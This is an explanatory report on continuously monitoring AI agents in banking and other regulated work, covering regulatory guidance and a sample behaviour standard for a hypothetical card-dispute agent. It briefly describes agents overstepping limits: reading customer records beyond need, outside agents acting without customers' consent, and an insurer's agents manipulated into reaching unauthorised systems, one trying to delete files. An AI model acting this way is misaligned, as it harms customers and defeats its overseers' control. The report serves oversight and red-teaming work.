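# Continuous Evaluation of Deployed AI Agents in Regulated Operations

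## Why access control is not enough for AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools. An agent settling a complaint can look up an account, read a letter, issue a payment and update a file, with each step depending on the result of the last. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies now let agents do this kind of work. The familiar safeguard is access control, the rules that specify which data and systems an identity may use and for which operations. Institutions need those rules, but an agent can follow them all and still treat customers badly. Continuous evaluation addresses this remaining risk. The institution writes down what counts as acceptable conduct, measures the agent's live work against it, and restricts or stops the agent when the work falls short.

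### Agents, predictions and scripts

AI agents differ from two older kinds of software, predictive models and fixed automation. A predictive model takes in data and returns an estimate, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, and a person or another program acts on it. Fixed automation acts by following steps that a programmer wrote in advance, such as refunding a customer if the merchant has not replied within 30 days. Anyone who wants to know why it issued a refund can find the line of code responsible. An agent also acts, but nobody has written out its steps in advance, and a small change in the wording of a request can lead it to take different ones.

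An agent's work is harder to judge than the output of other types of AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, compared the types in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. With a predictive model, an institution can compare predicted values with actual ones. Generative AI, which produces text and other content, has a range of acceptable outputs and often no single correct one, so assessing it takes more human judgement. With an agent, the institution must ask both whether the agent reached its goal and whether the steps it took were appropriate. The FSB called this "a live area of research" and noted that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. An evaluator therefore has to examine the agent's trajectory, which is the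 full sequence of inputs, tool calls (single requests to other software, for instance to fetch a transaction), intermediate steps and results in one case.

An operation is regulated when the law or a supervisor sets conditions on who may carry it out and how they must treat the people it affects. Those conditions apply whether a person or software performs the operation. In British insurance, advising on a policy or arranging one can require authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) by the law firm TLT. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, applies equally to automated and human decisions. Whether software that helps a customer conclude a contract is itself "arranging" insurance has to be analysed case by case, and TLT says the FCA has yet to produce definitive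 guidance. Boards and senior managers nonetheless remain accountable for the outcome. Most of the published material on agents in regulated work comes from finance, and its lessons may not carry over to hospitals or benefits offices.

### The question access control answers

Access control usually starts with roles. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "dispute handler", and every person or program in that role receives them. Attributes add conditions. For example, the case must be open, the refund must not exceed a set sum, and the account must belong to the customer who complained. Under the principle of least privilege, an identity should hold only the permissions its work requires.

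Access control based on roles and attributes checks each request and returns yes or no, depending on whether the identity may perform that operation on that resource under the current conditions. TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete* phrases the question as "Should user X access resource Y?" This check is valuable because it limits what an agent can do in one step, however badly the agent has gone wrong. O’Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA has called for clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

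The headline's "obsolete" is therefore an overstatement, and its author co-founded a firm that sells security products. But a yes-or-no check on whether an operation is permitted does miss a lot, including whether the customer deserved the refund. A series of permitted requests can add up to something nobody would have permitted as a whole. And when the agent fails to do something it should have done, there is no request to check.

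### An invented card-dispute agent

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to settle 2,000 card disputes a day. A dispute begins when a customer reports a payment she did not make or goods that never arrived. The agent reads the claim, the transaction record and the merchant's evidence, then grants or refuses a refund and writes to the customer. It may refund up to £200 without approval. Each day, people review a random 10% of its cases, or 200 disputes.

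Suppose the bank has set up access control carefully. The agent can open the records of customers with a live dispute, pay refunds into the account the disputed payment came from, and send letters. It cannot access mortgages or raise a credit limit. With these permissions, it could still pay 2,000 refunds of £200 in a day, a total of £400,000, and no request would be blocked. In each of the three hypothetical failures below, the agent stays within its permissions.

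The agent might refund the wrong customers, for example by favouring claims written in long, confident prose. A man who forgot about his £60 subscription could write three angry paragraphs and get his money back, while a woman whose card details were used by a thief could write one line and be refused. The man's refund passes every check because the agent has the right role, the case is open, the amount is below the limit and the account is his. The woman's refusal needs no payment permission because no money moves. Either decision might look like a close call on its own, so the pattern shows only across many cases. Cutting the limit to £50 would reduce the bank's loss on each bad refund, but the agent would choose between customers just as badly.

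The agent might also read records that the case does not need. To settle a disputed £30 taxi fare, it needs the transaction and perhaps the customer's other payments that evening, but it might also read her salary history and a branch manager's notes about her divorce. Its role covers the whole record because some fraud cases depend on such details. The Financial Stability Board's June draft advises firms to watch for agents "accessing customer records more broadly than required" as a possible sign of misuse or of a widening scope. *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, describes an agent that finds an anomaly while reconciling accounts, cannot resolve it, and queries the profiles of wealthy customers for comparison. Every call it makes is technically legitimate. The piece attributes the failure to "early deployments" but names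 no firm, so the example cannot count as evidence.

TechRadar describes a similar case in which the agent opens no restricted records. A retailer bars its AI sales assistant from personally identifiable data, then asks it to find customers likely to cancel. The assistant combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories into a list of specific people. This example is also hypothetical, but it describes a real difficulty with setting permissions record by record.

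Finally, the agent might leave out a required explanation. The bank's rules say that a refusal must give the reason and tell the customer how to contest it. Someone edits the agent's instructions to keep letters short, and customers start to receive a single sentence saying that the bank has closed the dispute. The agent still has permission to send letters, but that permission doesn't ensure that they include a reason. The omission also helps to hide the first failure, because customers who aren't told why they were refused or how to appeal are less able to complain, and complaints are one way the bank might have learned that it was refusing the wrong people.

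### Could better permissions close the gap?

Both trade articles propose tying access to purpose. In Computer Weekly's version, an agent may open the finance ledger only if its declared intent is reconciliation, and a request outside its task goes to a named human sponsor, who can override the block. This would probably catch some of the unnecessary reading. It would catch less in the card-dispute case, where the agent could truthfully label every lookup "dispute". A declared purpose also doesn't help determine whether the man with the subscription should have received his £60. Having people approve individual actions before they take effect can do more, but it requires staff and causes delays. The Financial Stability Board considered it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as use grows.

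A human clerk with the same permissions could also commit all three failures, and no bank would rely on access control alone to manage its clerks. Banks also train clerks and have supervisors read their files. But a clerk's bad habit affects only her own cases, while one flawed instruction to the agent can affect all 2,000. The agent's errors may also be unfamiliar. In June the FSB suggested adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped the line from its final guidance of 15 October, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, and told firms instead to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Agents need supervision as clerks do, but knowing how clerks go wrong is a poor guide to finding agents' errors.

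### The nearest documented cases

Limited searches found no public case of a regulated institution's own agent misbehaving within valid permissions. Institutions have little reason to publish such cases, so the lack of public cases is almost no evidence of how often this happens.

The closest events involve outside agents. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 22 October 2026, reported that unvetted AI agents were getting into customers' accounts at US banks. Many customers had handed over their usernames and passwords, so the logins were valid. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills says she also found evidence of actions that customers had apparently not authorised, such as calling the bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder.

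The banks had trouble classifying what agents did. An industry source in NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents* cautioned that nobody can call a transaction unauthorised if the customer shared the login. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* described the open problem as telling whether an agent is following the customer's instructions or attempting something the customer never intended, and a valid password does not help a bank do this. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, thought that most of the activity was customers delegating tasks to their own agents, and suggested that banks wanting to limit such agents could give them read-only access. That would prevent a payment but would do nothing about the phone call.

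This reporting only weakly supports the argument about a bank's own agents. Much of it relies on unnamed sources, Morgan Stanley said it had observed no unauthorised agent activity, and Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. The banks had also never approved these agents, and several blocked them. A bank that has deployed an agent to settle disputes, by contrast, wants it to have access to accounts.

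PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts an older case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount afterwards. No such policy existed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The chatbot was deployed to answer customers, and the harm came from a false answer.

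### Why approval testing loses force

Before launch, the hypothetical bank tests its agent on past disputes, finds the results good enough and approves it. These results become the baseline for comparing the agent's later behaviour. Even at launch, the test has gaps. The Financial Stability Board warned in June that an agent's wrong actions may appear only in live use.

After that, the agent's behaviour can drift, meaning that it changes relative to the baseline. Drift may or may not breach the bank's standard. An agent that begins to write warmer letters, for example, has drifted harmlessly. The FSB's glossary defines two narrower terms. Data drift means that the data used to build or run a system are no longer appropriate, and model drift means that the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs has changed. Either can cause an agent's behaviour to drift.

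An agent's performance can change after approval, mostly for ordinary reasons. The FSB noted that suppliers may replace the model underneath a product without adequate notice. Its final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that an agent's actions and capabilities may change, particularly once it has new tools or prompts. The caseload can also shift while the agent stays the same. If a ticket seller collapses and hundreds of customers dispute their concert payments in one week, the agent faces a kind of case that barely featured in its test. Of these changes, only a new tool would normally show up in the bank's access records, because the others can leave every permission as it was on the day of approval.

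An annex to the Financial Stability Board's draft describes an institution that is starting to use agents. The institution tests the full range of permitted tasks, repeats the tests at different times to look for deviations, and has staff try to make an agent take forbidden actions. Its agents have no access to financial accounts and no contact with customers, yet staff still check samples of their work after launch. The case for continued checking is stronger for the card-dispute agent, which pays out money and writes to customers.

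### From definition to re-approval

Continued checking works as a cycle. The bank first defines acceptable conduct for one agent in one use in a written, measurable behaviour standard, which might require, for example, that every refusal gives a reason. It then records trajectories, because the letter to the taxi passenger would not reveal that the agent had read about her divorce. It scores completed cases against the standard and compares the scores over time with the baseline and with limits set in advance, to detect a decline. The FSB's draft favours setting thresholds before the results come in, and states that monitoring an agent may need to cover specific actions as well as output.

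When the scores cross a limit, people intervene, for example by restricting the agent to drafting decisions for staff to approve or by switching it off. This depends on human oversight, meaning that people have the information, authority and time to check, override or stop an agent. The Financial Stability Board adds that they also need an incentive. A reviewer judged only on the number of files closed has little reason to reopen one.

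The bank then repairs the fault, retests the agent and re-approves it with a new baseline before restoring its powers. It also needs to retest and re-approve the agent after giving it a new model, instruction or tool, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the changed agent may behave differently from the one it approved.

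## What regulators require after deployment

How much of this cycle an institution must carry out depends on whether it is set out in law, supervisory expectations or voluntary guidance. Laws are binding, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Supervisory expectations describe how a supervisor thinks a firm should run itself. Departing from them isn't an offence, but examiners ask about them and can use other powers against a firm they consider badly run. There is no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance. The Financial Stability Board's advice on monitoring agents is detailed but voluntary, while the main binding rules in Britain and the EU apply to agents without mentioning them.

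### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB cannot bind firms. Its June draft offers the 12 sound practices as a "menu" for financial institutions of every type and states that they are not intended to set an international standard. Firms that follow them must still obey local law. The practices remained voluntary in the final report of 15 October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Four practices apply to the whole organisation and cover AI strategy, accountability, how AI fits into existing risk management, and keeping up with changes in the technology. The other eight apply to individual uses of AI and cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

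The FSB expects more of large, complex institutions and of AI in critical functions. A small lender that uses AI to summarise internal meetings could reasonably apply only a few of the practices, while a bank whose agent issues customer refunds would need most of them.

Although the practices are voluntary, supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet obligations they already have, according to *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm Linklaters. This seems likely for agents, because a supervisor deciding whether a bank controlled its agent adequately needs some description of adequate control, and few official descriptions are as detailed as the draft's.

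### Thresholds and monitoring in Practice 9

Practice 9 covers performance management, including testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. The June draft divides performance into several dimensions. Accuracy is how close results are to the correct ones, and range is how widely they spread. Robustness is how well a system copes with new conditions. Stability is whether the same request gets the same answer at different times. Firms also test extreme inputs to find where performance breaks down.

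Stability could matter as much as accuracy for the card-dispute agent. If the bank submits the same £30 taxi claim ten times and the agent refunds it seven times, the agent can evidently handle such a claim, but the customer's result depends partly on luck. The draft describes this as a gap between capability and reliability, where a system can perform an operation but not consistently enough to be relied on.

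Firms then set thresholds that separate acceptable results from those worth investigating and those that suggest significant problems. Each range of values, with its fixed response, is called a tolerance band. The bank might accept up to four wrong decisions in the day's 200 reviewed cases, investigate if there are five to nine, and restrict the agent if there are ten or more. The FSB prefers firms to choose these numbers before they see the results. A manager who sets the limit after seeing seven errors can too easily decide that seven is acceptable.

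The draft acknowledges that setting thresholds in advance may be harder for agents, and it gives no numerical thresholds for agents or any other type of AI. A bank could therefore follow Practice 9 closely and still tolerate many bad decisions if it had set loose limits beforehand. Under the draft, firms should review their thresholds periodically, but no outside party checks whether the original limits were strict enough.

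Monitoring after launch should confirm that the system keeps performing well against real outcomes and catch material departures from the intended design early enough for the firm to respond. The draft suggests testing on new data, repeating pre-launch tests, looking for drift and assigning staff to try to break the system. It also advises firms to check periodically that their measures still suit the work. There is no fixed timetable, because the frequency and intensity of checks should depend on the risk.

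The Financial Stability Board adds that monitoring agents may involve regularly assessing specific actions or consequences as well as output. An evaluator who looks only at the refund would pass the taxi claim even though the agent read more than it needed to. The evaluator would also pass a case in which the agent guessed correctly without opening the merchant's evidence.

Assessing actions requires records of them. The draft's section on human oversight suggests documenting the reasoning behind each decision the agent makes alone, the data and tools it used, and the outcome. The record of the outcome may include the agent's own interpretation of success, which could reveal that its goal differs from the bank's. For example, the agent might mark a dispute as resolved once it has sent a letter, when the bank wants the right customers refunded.

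Some decisions have no known correct result. A customer who is wrongly refused and gives up leaves no sign of the error. In such cases the FSB suggests benchmarking, which compares the system's output with another system or source of information. The comparison is most useful when the alternative uses different data or methods, since two agents built on the same model could make the same mistake. The draft also proposes using subject-matter experts as evaluators where no verified answer exists.

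The firm's response should fit the result. Mild concern may warrant more testing and closer monitoring, while poor results may mean updating, rebuilding or retiring the system. In the meantime, the firm can add human oversight or confine the system to lower-risk work. The FSB regards many of these measures as temporary until the firm fixes the underlying fault. It also recommends giving responsibility for monitoring to staff who did not design or develop the system. This is sensible because designers have a stake in the system's success and are likely to hold the assumptions that produced its faults.

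### What changed between June and October

The FSB's final report makes stronger recommendations on agents than the draft did. According to CNA, the FSB made the change because of feedback on the draft, institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls involved. The FSB now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, and recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval.

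The draft had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for transactions above a certain value, but basing triggers on risk could change which decisions a person reviews. The card-dispute agent sends refunds above its £200 limit to a person but never sends refusals, however much they harm the customer. A risk-based trigger might also cover refusals where the customer reports a theft or says she cannot pay her rent.

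DIGIT reports that the FSB also added material on documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The final report includes a case study of a large life insurer that found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. These attempts would have crossed access-control limits, so they are not examples of an agent misbehaving within its permissions. But they support the advice to have staff deliberately attack an agent, since ordinary test cases might never have prompted such behaviour.

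DIGIT summarises the final Practice 9 as regular testing, assessment and monitoring to ensure that systems keep performing reliably and appropriately, which matches the draft's approach. None of DIGIT, CNA or PYMNTS reports a change to the thresholds or to the point about assessing actions, though short news articles could easily omit one.

### Model risk guidance in the United States

Bank supervisors had a method for checking mathematical models long before AI agents existed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published guidance on validating models in 2000. In April 2011, it and the Federal Reserve issued a fuller version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. This guidance set supervisory expectations but was not law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation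 (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 for the banks it supervises with more than $1 billion in assets.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A bank could lose money or treat customers unfairly because the model contained an error, or because staff used a sound model for the wrong purpose. The main safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed.

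Validation had three parts. Reviewers assessed whether the model's design made sense. They then monitored it in use, checking that it worked as intended and comparing it with alternatives. Finally, they analysed outcomes, for example by comparing predicted loan losses with actual losses. The agencies wanted banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if conditions required.

SR 11-7 also treated staff overrides of a model's output as a sign that the model probably needed revision if the overrides were frequent or consistently improved the results. A bank could apply this to an agent by counting how often reviewers reverse its refunds and refusals. An annual review, however, would be far too slow as the main check, because the card-dispute agent settles 2,000 cases a day, or 730,000 a year.

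The definition of a model fit agents poorly because it required a quantitative estimate, such as a fraud score, whereas an agent might issue a refund, send a letter or decide to open another record. Banks and supervisors could interpret the definition broadly enough to include agents, or apply the same methods without deciding whether an agent was a model.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, which they described as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance still covers conventional statistical and machine-learning models, but the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly.

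Oddly, this exclusion means the guidance can cover a conventional model but not the agent that uses it. Suppose an American bank's dispute agent uses a separate model to estimate the probability that a payment was fraudulent. The guidance would cover the accuracy of the estimate but not what the agent did with it, such as ignoring a 95% probability of fraud because the customer's letter was short. The bank still has to manage the agent's risks under its general obligations and obey consumer law, but it has no supervisory text that specifies how to validate and monitor an agent.

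The agencies had a reasonable argument for waiting, since little is known about how to measure agents. But excluding agents from the guidance because they change quickly also excludes them from its advice on monitoring, which is most useful for systems that change. A cautious bank would probably still apply the older practices of independent review, outcome analysis and override tracking to its agents.

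### Britain's wider definition of a model

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of British banks and insurers, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. SS1/23 is a supervisory expectation for UK-incorporated banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not cover insurers or smaller banks without that permission.

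SS1/23 does not mention agents, but its definition of a model is wider than the American one because it allows inputs and outputs to be qualitative as well as quantitative. It suits a language model that reads a customer's complaint and writes a decision much better than a definition limited to numerical estimates would. It is less clear whether the definition also covers the rest of the agent, such as its instructions and payment tool. A bank that validated only the language model would miss many of the changes that affect an agent's conduct, including the edited instruction that removed reasons from refusal letters.

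The principles require firms to keep an inventory of their models and to grade them by importance and complexity. The PRA lists explainability, the use of unstructured data and possible bias among the factors that affect complexity, so the card-dispute agent would probably receive a high grade. Models with higher grades require more intensive validation and monitoring.

In Practice 9, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) refers firms to three principles in SS1/23. Under these, a firm tests a model during development (principle 3.3), monitors whether it keeps performing as intended (principle 4.4), and periodically revalidates it to check whether the original approval still holds (principle 4.5). SS1/23 gives a British bank with an approved capital model a stronger reason to monitor its agent than the FSB's voluntary text does, but it does not cover an insurer running an identical agent.

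### Customer outcomes under the Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, which the FCA brought into force in July 2023, is binding on banks, insurers, payment companies and other firms the FCA regulates when they serve retail customers. TLT notes that the Duty treats automated and human decisions alike, so it covers agents without singling them out.

Firms must regularly monitor the outcomes their customers receive. They must also look for groups who fare worse than others, with particular attention to customers in vulnerable circumstances, and act if they find a problem. At least once a year, the firm's board must review and approve an assessment of whether customers are getting good outcomes.

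The requirement to compare groups matters most for the agent that favours claims written in long, confident prose. Customers who speak English as a second language or have dyslexia may write shorter claims and receive fewer refunds. A reviewer reading one file at a time could find each refusal defensible, so the bank would have to combine its reviews and compare refund rates for similar disputes. Its 200 daily reviews produce 6,000 cases in 30 days, which may be enough for common groups but too few for rare ones. The bank would also need to know which group each customer belongs to, which banks often don't record.

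The Duty also covers communications, which must give customers the information they need in a form they can understand. A bank that checked its refusal letters against this requirement would notice when they shrank to a single sentence. It would have less reason to notice the agent reading a salary history while handling the taxi claim, because the customer gets the same refund either way. That failure falls mainly under data protection law, which requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for their purpose. A bank that relied on the Consumer Duty alone to decide what to measure would therefore monitor its agent's results closely but monitor too little of how the agent reached them.

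The FCA lets firms choose their own measures and doesn't specify how many cases to review, how large a difference between groups is too large, or how quickly a firm must detect it. A breach can still lead to enforcement, so these choices have legal consequences.

### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is also law, and a company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Agents easily meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions, although the Act does not name agents as a separate category.

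The duties described here apply only to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. In finance, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. In public services, they include systems that authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk, depending on how EU product law treats the device.

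Settling card disputes is not on the list. If the hypothetical bank operated in the EU, probably none of these monitoring duties would apply to its agent, even if it paid or refused 2,000 claims a day. They would probably all apply if the bank used an agent to decide who could have a credit card. The list reflects the areas where lawmakers thought people had most to lose, so it is little help in predicting how often an agent will go wrong.

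The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name to it, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 12, the provider must build a high-risk system so that it records events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in operation. This comes close to requiring trajectories, but the Article does not specify whether an agent's log must contain every tool call and intermediate step. A log of only the claim, the decision and the time would be little help in finding out why the agent refused a customer.

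Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding or stopping it. Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the AI system's life to check that it still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. This requirement seems well suited to agents, which may exchange requests with other agents that their provider has never tested.

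Under Article 26, a deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system's operation. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A bank that builds a high-risk agent for its own use has the duties of both provider and deployer, even if it buys the underlying language model from someone else.

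Under Article 26, a financial institution that complies with EU financial law on internal governance is deemed to have met the deployer's duty to monitor, and it keeps its logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Article 72 similarly lets a financial institution that provides a high-risk credit or insurance system build post-market monitoring into its existing arrangements. These provisions save institutions from running two parallel systems of control, but they also make the quality of monitoring depend on governance rules that lawmakers mostly wrote before agents existed. The duty to assign competent people to oversight still applies.

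None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A European benefits office that launches an agent today has more than a year before the Act requires it to keep logs or monitor the agent's decisions, although administrative and data protection law already applies.

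### The dispute over prescriptive rules

The FSB closed the consultation on its draft on 22 July 2026. Its *Summary of document history* (2026) lists responses from trade bodies such as the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks, from technology and standards organisations, and from individuals. Some respondents wanted to keep the practices general, while others wanted firmer requirements for evidence.

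The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital-markets firms, argued for a principles-based approach. It wanted the practices to be proportionate to risk and technology-neutral, and opposed turning them or the accompanying case studies into prescriptive rules. GFMA has an interest in opposing such rules because its members would bear the cost, but its argument has merit. Researchers are still working out how to assess agents, so a test written into rules in 2026 could soon measure the wrong thing. The right test for a card-dispute agent would also be of little use for assessing an agent that reconciles securities trades. Case studies are an especially weak basis for rules because they describe what suited one institution.

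The weakness of relying on principles is that firms largely assess themselves. Two banks could run the same agent on the same kind of dispute, and one could investigate after five errors in 200 cases while the other waited for 20. Both could claim to follow Practice 9, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had complied.

Devin, who responded as an individual, proposed adding a condition that firms must be able to produce evidence for individual decisions where they rely materially on AI. The condition would apply to credit decisions, claims handling and customer outcomes, but not to administrative support or everyday productivity tools. For the card-dispute agent, the bank might need to be able to show which evidence led to a particular refusal, which instructions the agent was following and whether anyone reviewed the case. Devin argued that this would make the practices easier to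 test without requiring the FSB to prescribe a technical design or a type of control.

Another individual respondent, Stephen T, wanted controls that examiners could check, including tested deactivation of agents. A bank may have a procedure for switching off its agent but never have tried it on a working day with hundreds of disputes unfinished. If banks had to test the procedure, they would find out whether it works, and an examiner could check the result without knowing much about AI.

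Stephen T also warned that agent activity that looks harmless to each institution could be dangerous in aggregate, for example if criminals used agents to move money rapidly through many banks. If the banks' automated defences then froze assets at the same time, they could disrupt payments or leave firms short of cash. He wanted institutions to share information about fraud involving agents. Better thresholds at one bank would not solve this problem, because the pattern appears only in the combined data.

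GFMA's and Devin's positions are less opposed than they look. GFMA's objection is strongest against rules that fix a particular test or error rate. Devin's proposal would let the firm choose the test but require it to keep evidence of what happened, which should remain useful as agents change. Detailed records are expensive to store and contain sensitive customer data, but a bank needs most of this evidence anyway, because it will struggle to correct a mistaken refusal or answer the customer's complaint if it cannot reconstruct what happened.

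The final report remained voluntary and adaptable, as GFMA wanted. Its additions on documentation and approval triggers partly met other respondents' requests for more specific controls. The FSB plans to update the practices as the technology develops, according to DIGIT.

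## Turning rules into a measurable standard

Rules such as the Consumer Duty describe what customers should receive in terms that are too broad to count, such as "good outcomes". Before the bank can measure its agent, it has to turn each duty into something a reviewer can look for in a case file. Firms find this hard. *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* (Goel) summarises a workshop that the Alan Turing Institute held with the FCA in April 2026 for more than 30 leaders from banks, insurers and regulators. Participants complained of too many metrics and dashboards and too little clarity about which outcomes were acceptable. Even if a dashboard shows that 2% of refusals were wrong, someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

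The agent addendum to the Australian Government's AI technical standard requires public agencies to measure how often each agent completes its tasks and to re-validate agents periodically, but it too leaves open what success rate an agent must reach.

### From a duty to a number

The refusal letters that shrank to one sentence fall under the Consumer Duty's requirement for clear communications. The bank then works out the required conduct, meaning what the agent must do to meet that duty in this job. In this case, every refusal letter must give the reason and tell the customer how to contest the decision.

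Next, the bank picks an observable event that would show a failure, such as "the letter gave no reason." "The letter was unclear" is a poor choice because two reviewers could read the same letter and disagree. The bank then measures the share of letters in which the event occurred.

A share also needs a population, the set of cases the bank divides by, and a manager could make a failure rate look lower just by choosing a larger one. Suppose the agent refuses 600 of its 2,000 daily disputes, so about 60 of the 200 cases people review are refusals. If six of those refusal letters lack a reason, the failure rate is 3% of reviewed cases but 10% of refusals. The bank should use the second figure, because cases that end in a refund have no refusal letter.

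Finally, the bank sets the tolerance band and names an owner who must respond when the measure leaves it. Goel reported that different parts of a business can interpret its risk appetite differently. Naming one owner keeps the disputes and compliance teams from each assuming that the other is responding. The owner should not be able to loosen the band alone.

Each step from rule to measure loses some of the rule's meaning. An engineer whose target is to eliminate letters without reasons could add "your claim did not meet our criteria" to all of them, and the measure would fall to zero while customers learned nothing. Workshop participants discussed this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The bank could also count a second event, such as a stated reason that doesn't match the evidence in the file. It should also reread the original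 duty periodically and check whether a letter that passes would satisfy it.

### Prohibitions, error rates and duties to act

Some events, such as a refund paid into a stranger's account, are serious enough for the bank to act on the first occurrence. The agent's permissions let it pay only the account the disputed payment came from, so a misdirected refund would mean a control had failed or the agent was working from the wrong customer's file. Either fault could already be affecting other cases. The Financial Stability Board's June draft likewise lists prohibited actions among the boundaries that firms place on agents.

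A daily sample is a poor way to enforce a prohibition. If people review 10% of cases, they have a 90% chance of missing a single misdirected refund. The bank should have ordinary software compare the two account numbers in every refund, which costs almost nothing. Prohibitions work best when the event is this easy to recognise. A prohibition such as "Never treat a customer unfairly" would stop the agent whenever a reviewer disagreed with a close decision.

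Deciding who deserves a refund takes judgement, and competent people sometimes get it wrong. The bank can learn little about the agent from one mistaken refusal, so it measures how often such mistakes occur and acts on that rate.

Rules that require the agent to act need separate treatment because the agent breaks them by omission. Suppose the bank requires the agent to pass a dispute to a trained member of staff when the customer shows signs of vulnerability, such as mentioning a recent bereavement. To assess compliance, the bank has to search the cases the agent kept for customers it should have passed on, since the cases it escalated don't include them.

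These failures are also easy to miss in an overall error rate. If 2% of disputes involve signs of vulnerability, a bank that reviews 200 cases a day will see about 120 such disputes in 30 days. An agent that missed 24 of them would have failed a fifth of the customers who most needed a person, but only 0.4% of the 6,000 cases reviewed. The bank therefore needs to calculate a separate error rate for vulnerable customers. It also needs to measure unnecessary escalations, because an agent could avoid missing any vulnerable customer by passing every dispute to staff.

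Two recent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) give agents credit for restraint and escalation. In *FraudBench* (2026), a simulated caller tries to get a banking agent to do something unsafe, and the agent may have to refuse or escalate to succeed. *Bank-World* (2026) includes a refund that the agent cannot finish preparing because an instruction from the account's co-owner is missing. To pass, the agent must ask the deposits team for the instruction, but it need not receive a reply during the test. This is a sensible way to score a duty to act, because the agent controls whether it asks but not how fast colleagues answer. The bank could likewise score the agent on whether it hands vulnerable customers over to staff, and time the staff's response separately.

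### The card-dispute standard

The table below shows a possible behaviour standard for the card-dispute agent. The figures are illustrative, and no regulator has set them. A bank with larger refunds or more vulnerable customers could reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Duty | Required conduct | Event that counts | Measure and population | Tolerance bands | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep customers' money safe | Pay refunds only into the account the disputed payment came from | A refund goes to a stranger's account | Number of events among all refunds | Any event stops the agent | Head of payments |
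| Settle disputes correctly | Grant refunds that customers are owed, refuse the rest and explain why | A serious error | Share of the day's 200 randomly reviewed cases with at least one serious error | Up to 1%: continue. Above 1% and below 3%: investigate. 3% or more: restrict | Head of disputes |
| Explain refusals | Give the reason and the way to contest it | A letter lacks either | Share of reviewed refusals over five days | Same as for serious errors | Head of disputes |
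| Protect vulnerable customers | Pass them to trained staff the same day | The agent keeps the case | Share of reviewed customers with signs of vulnerability over 30 days | Up to 5%: continue. Above 5% and below 10%: investigate. 10% or more: restrict | Head of customer care |
| Use only necessary data | Open only records the dispute needs | The agent opens an unrelated record | Share of all cases, from trajectories | Same as for serious errors | Data protection officer |

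A serious error is a case outcome or action that the standard classes as materially harmful or unlawful. The bank has to list these errors before reviewers start work. The list might include refusing a refund to a customer who was owed one, sending a refusal without a reason and failing to escalate a vulnerable customer. It would not include a misspelled merchant name. In a day's sample of 200, the bank accepts up to two serious errors, investigates at three to five and restricts the agent at six or more. These limits are tighter than limits on all wrong decisions would be, because they exclude trivial ones.

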